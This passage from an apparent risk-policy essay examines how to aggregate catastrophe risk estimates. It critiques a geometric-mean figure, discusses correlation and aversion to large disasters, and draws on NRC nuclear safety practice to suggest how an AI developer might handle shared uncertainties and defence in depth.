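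The essay's headline figure of 1.6% is also a problem because it is a geometric mean of odds, which averages the logarithms of the odds and so gives very low estimates a lot of influence. If a risk is equally likely to be 1% or 49%, the expected risk is 25%, but the geometric mean of odds gives about 9%. An insurer that based its premiums on 9% would lose money. Bates has only a weak preference for this average and regards the distribution as the real result. Other critics objected that a model in which six things must all go wrong leaves out other routes to catastrophe, and Bates agreed that doubts about the model's structure needed separate treatment. The essay makes a good case for investigating cruxes, but nobody should add its 1.6% figure to other expected risks.

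### One large disaster or many small ones

An insurer cares about its worst year as well as its average one. Suppose one company insures against all four catastrophes and could pay for one in a year but not for two. If the catastrophes are independent once the sizes of the risks are known, the chance of two or more in a year is about one in 54,000 in version A and one in 10,000 in version B. The company would need to hold more capital or charge more in version B.

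Societies may also care whether deaths are concentrated in a single event. In 1980, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, which advises the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, proposed giving extra weight to rare accidents with many early deaths. According to the NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a history published in 2025, the committee's trial proposal used a risk aversion coefficient of 1.2. If the coefficient is applied as an exponent, one accident with 1,000 deaths would count as $1000^{1.2}$, or about 4,000, while a thousand accidents with one death each would count as 1,000.

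The committee wanted to give the industry an incentive to make the worst accidents less severe. Other reasons for such a weight are that a disaster killing thousands at once can overwhelm hospitals and destroy a community, and that a large enough one may leave nobody to rebuild.

The objection to the exponent is that each victim of a small accident loses just as much as each victim of a large one. The committee tentatively proposed spending up to $5 million to prevent one equivalent early death. With the exponent, that would allow about $20 million for each actual death prevented in the 1,000-death accident. The same money would save four times as many people if it were spent on preventing single-death accidents at $5 million each.

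Much of this dispute disappears if the analyst counts overwhelmed hospitals and ruined communities as separate harms. The remaining question is whether to accept more deaths overall to avoid concentrated deaths that have no such further effects. The case for doing so is weaker because more people would die.

Aversion to large disasters doesn't by itself make correlation matter. With the 1.2 exponent, a biological attack that kills 100,000 people counts as a million deaths, and a cyberattack that kills 1,000 counts as about 4,000. The developer can still multiply each weight by the expected probability and add the results, whatever the correlation. Correlation matters to her only if she treats two catastrophes in the same year as one larger disaster, and even then two attacks that kill 1,000 people each count for only 15% more than they would separately. Correlation does matter to the insurer,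 because a second claim bankrupts it.

### What nuclear regulators compare with their limits

Nuclear regulation is a working example of risk limits under deep uncertainty. *RG 1.174, Rev. 3* (2018), an NRC guide for owners who want to change a plant's license terms, compares mean risk estimates, not upper bounds, with its risk guidelines. The NRC will review a change that adds less than one in a million to a reactor's yearly core damage frequency without a calculation of the total frequency. If the change adds between one in a million and one in 100,000, the owner must reasonably show that the total is below one in 10,000. The NRC would not normally consider a larger increase.

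NRC staff explained in 1999 that the agency's safety goals implicitly account for uncertainty because they refer to the mean of the distribution. A long upper tail raises the mean, so an owner who knows little about a serious failure can't meet the goal just by reporting a low typical value.

The NRC also adds the means for different hazards, such as fires, floods and earthquakes. It justifies this by saying that the hazards are independent, but a sum of means doesn't require independence. More usefully, it warns that analysts often study the less important hazards with cruder and more pessimistic methods, so a total may combine realistic figures with inflated ones.

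The review starts by comparing the mean with the guideline. The agency considers means adequate for dealing with uncertainty about parameters, but not with doubts about the model or what it leaves out. The owner must therefore show that reasonable alternative assumptions would not significantly change the result, for example by repeating the calculation with them. A result far below the guideline may need only a simple bounding calculation, while one close to it needs much more detail. If an alternative assumption pushes the result over the guideline, the owner can look for compensating measures, increase monitoring, or redesign the proposed change so that the doubtful assumption no longer affects the decision.

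In the *NUREG-1855 Training Course*, the NRC tells decision-makers to find out whether any uncertainties could challenge the guidelines, and whether they can identify and remedy the causes of the largest ones. In effect, they are looking for uncertainties that could change the decision. The regulator uses the upper part of the distribution to help decide what to investigate, but sets no separate limit for it.

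Under this approach, the developer in the four-threat example would need to do a detailed review if the limit on the mean were 1%, because her expected total of 0.704% is close to it. The expected total would exceed 1% if each crux had more than a 7.9% chance of failing, and with an estimate of 4%, she can't confidently rule that out. If a crux has failed, the expected total is 8% in version B and 2.5% in version A, where only one of the four estimates changes.

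But the nuclear standard might not require that second calculation. Under that standard, an alternative assumption is reasonable only if experts broadly accept it and its technical basis is at least as sound as the original's. A possibility with a 4% chance would probably not qualify. An AI regulator who copied this test could therefore miss the shared crux, even though its failure accounts for almost half of the expected total.

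Nuclear regulators also protect against such omissions by not letting the calculated risk settle the decision. The NRC requires owners to preserve defence in depth, which means several layers of protection that don't all depend on the same equipment or assumptions. Owners must check whether a change creates a new way for several layers to fail together. Similarly, the 1980 committee doubted that anyone could show with very high confidence that large-scale melting of reactor fuel was much rarer than one in 10,000 a year, so it also proposed a limit on how often a melt would lead to a large release of radioactivity.

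For an AI developer, the equivalent would be safeguards that still work if her tests turn out to be invalid. If these safeguards halved the total risk in that case, from 8% to 4%, the expected total in version B would fall from 0.704% to 0.544%. She would not need to know whether the tests were valid to get this benefit.
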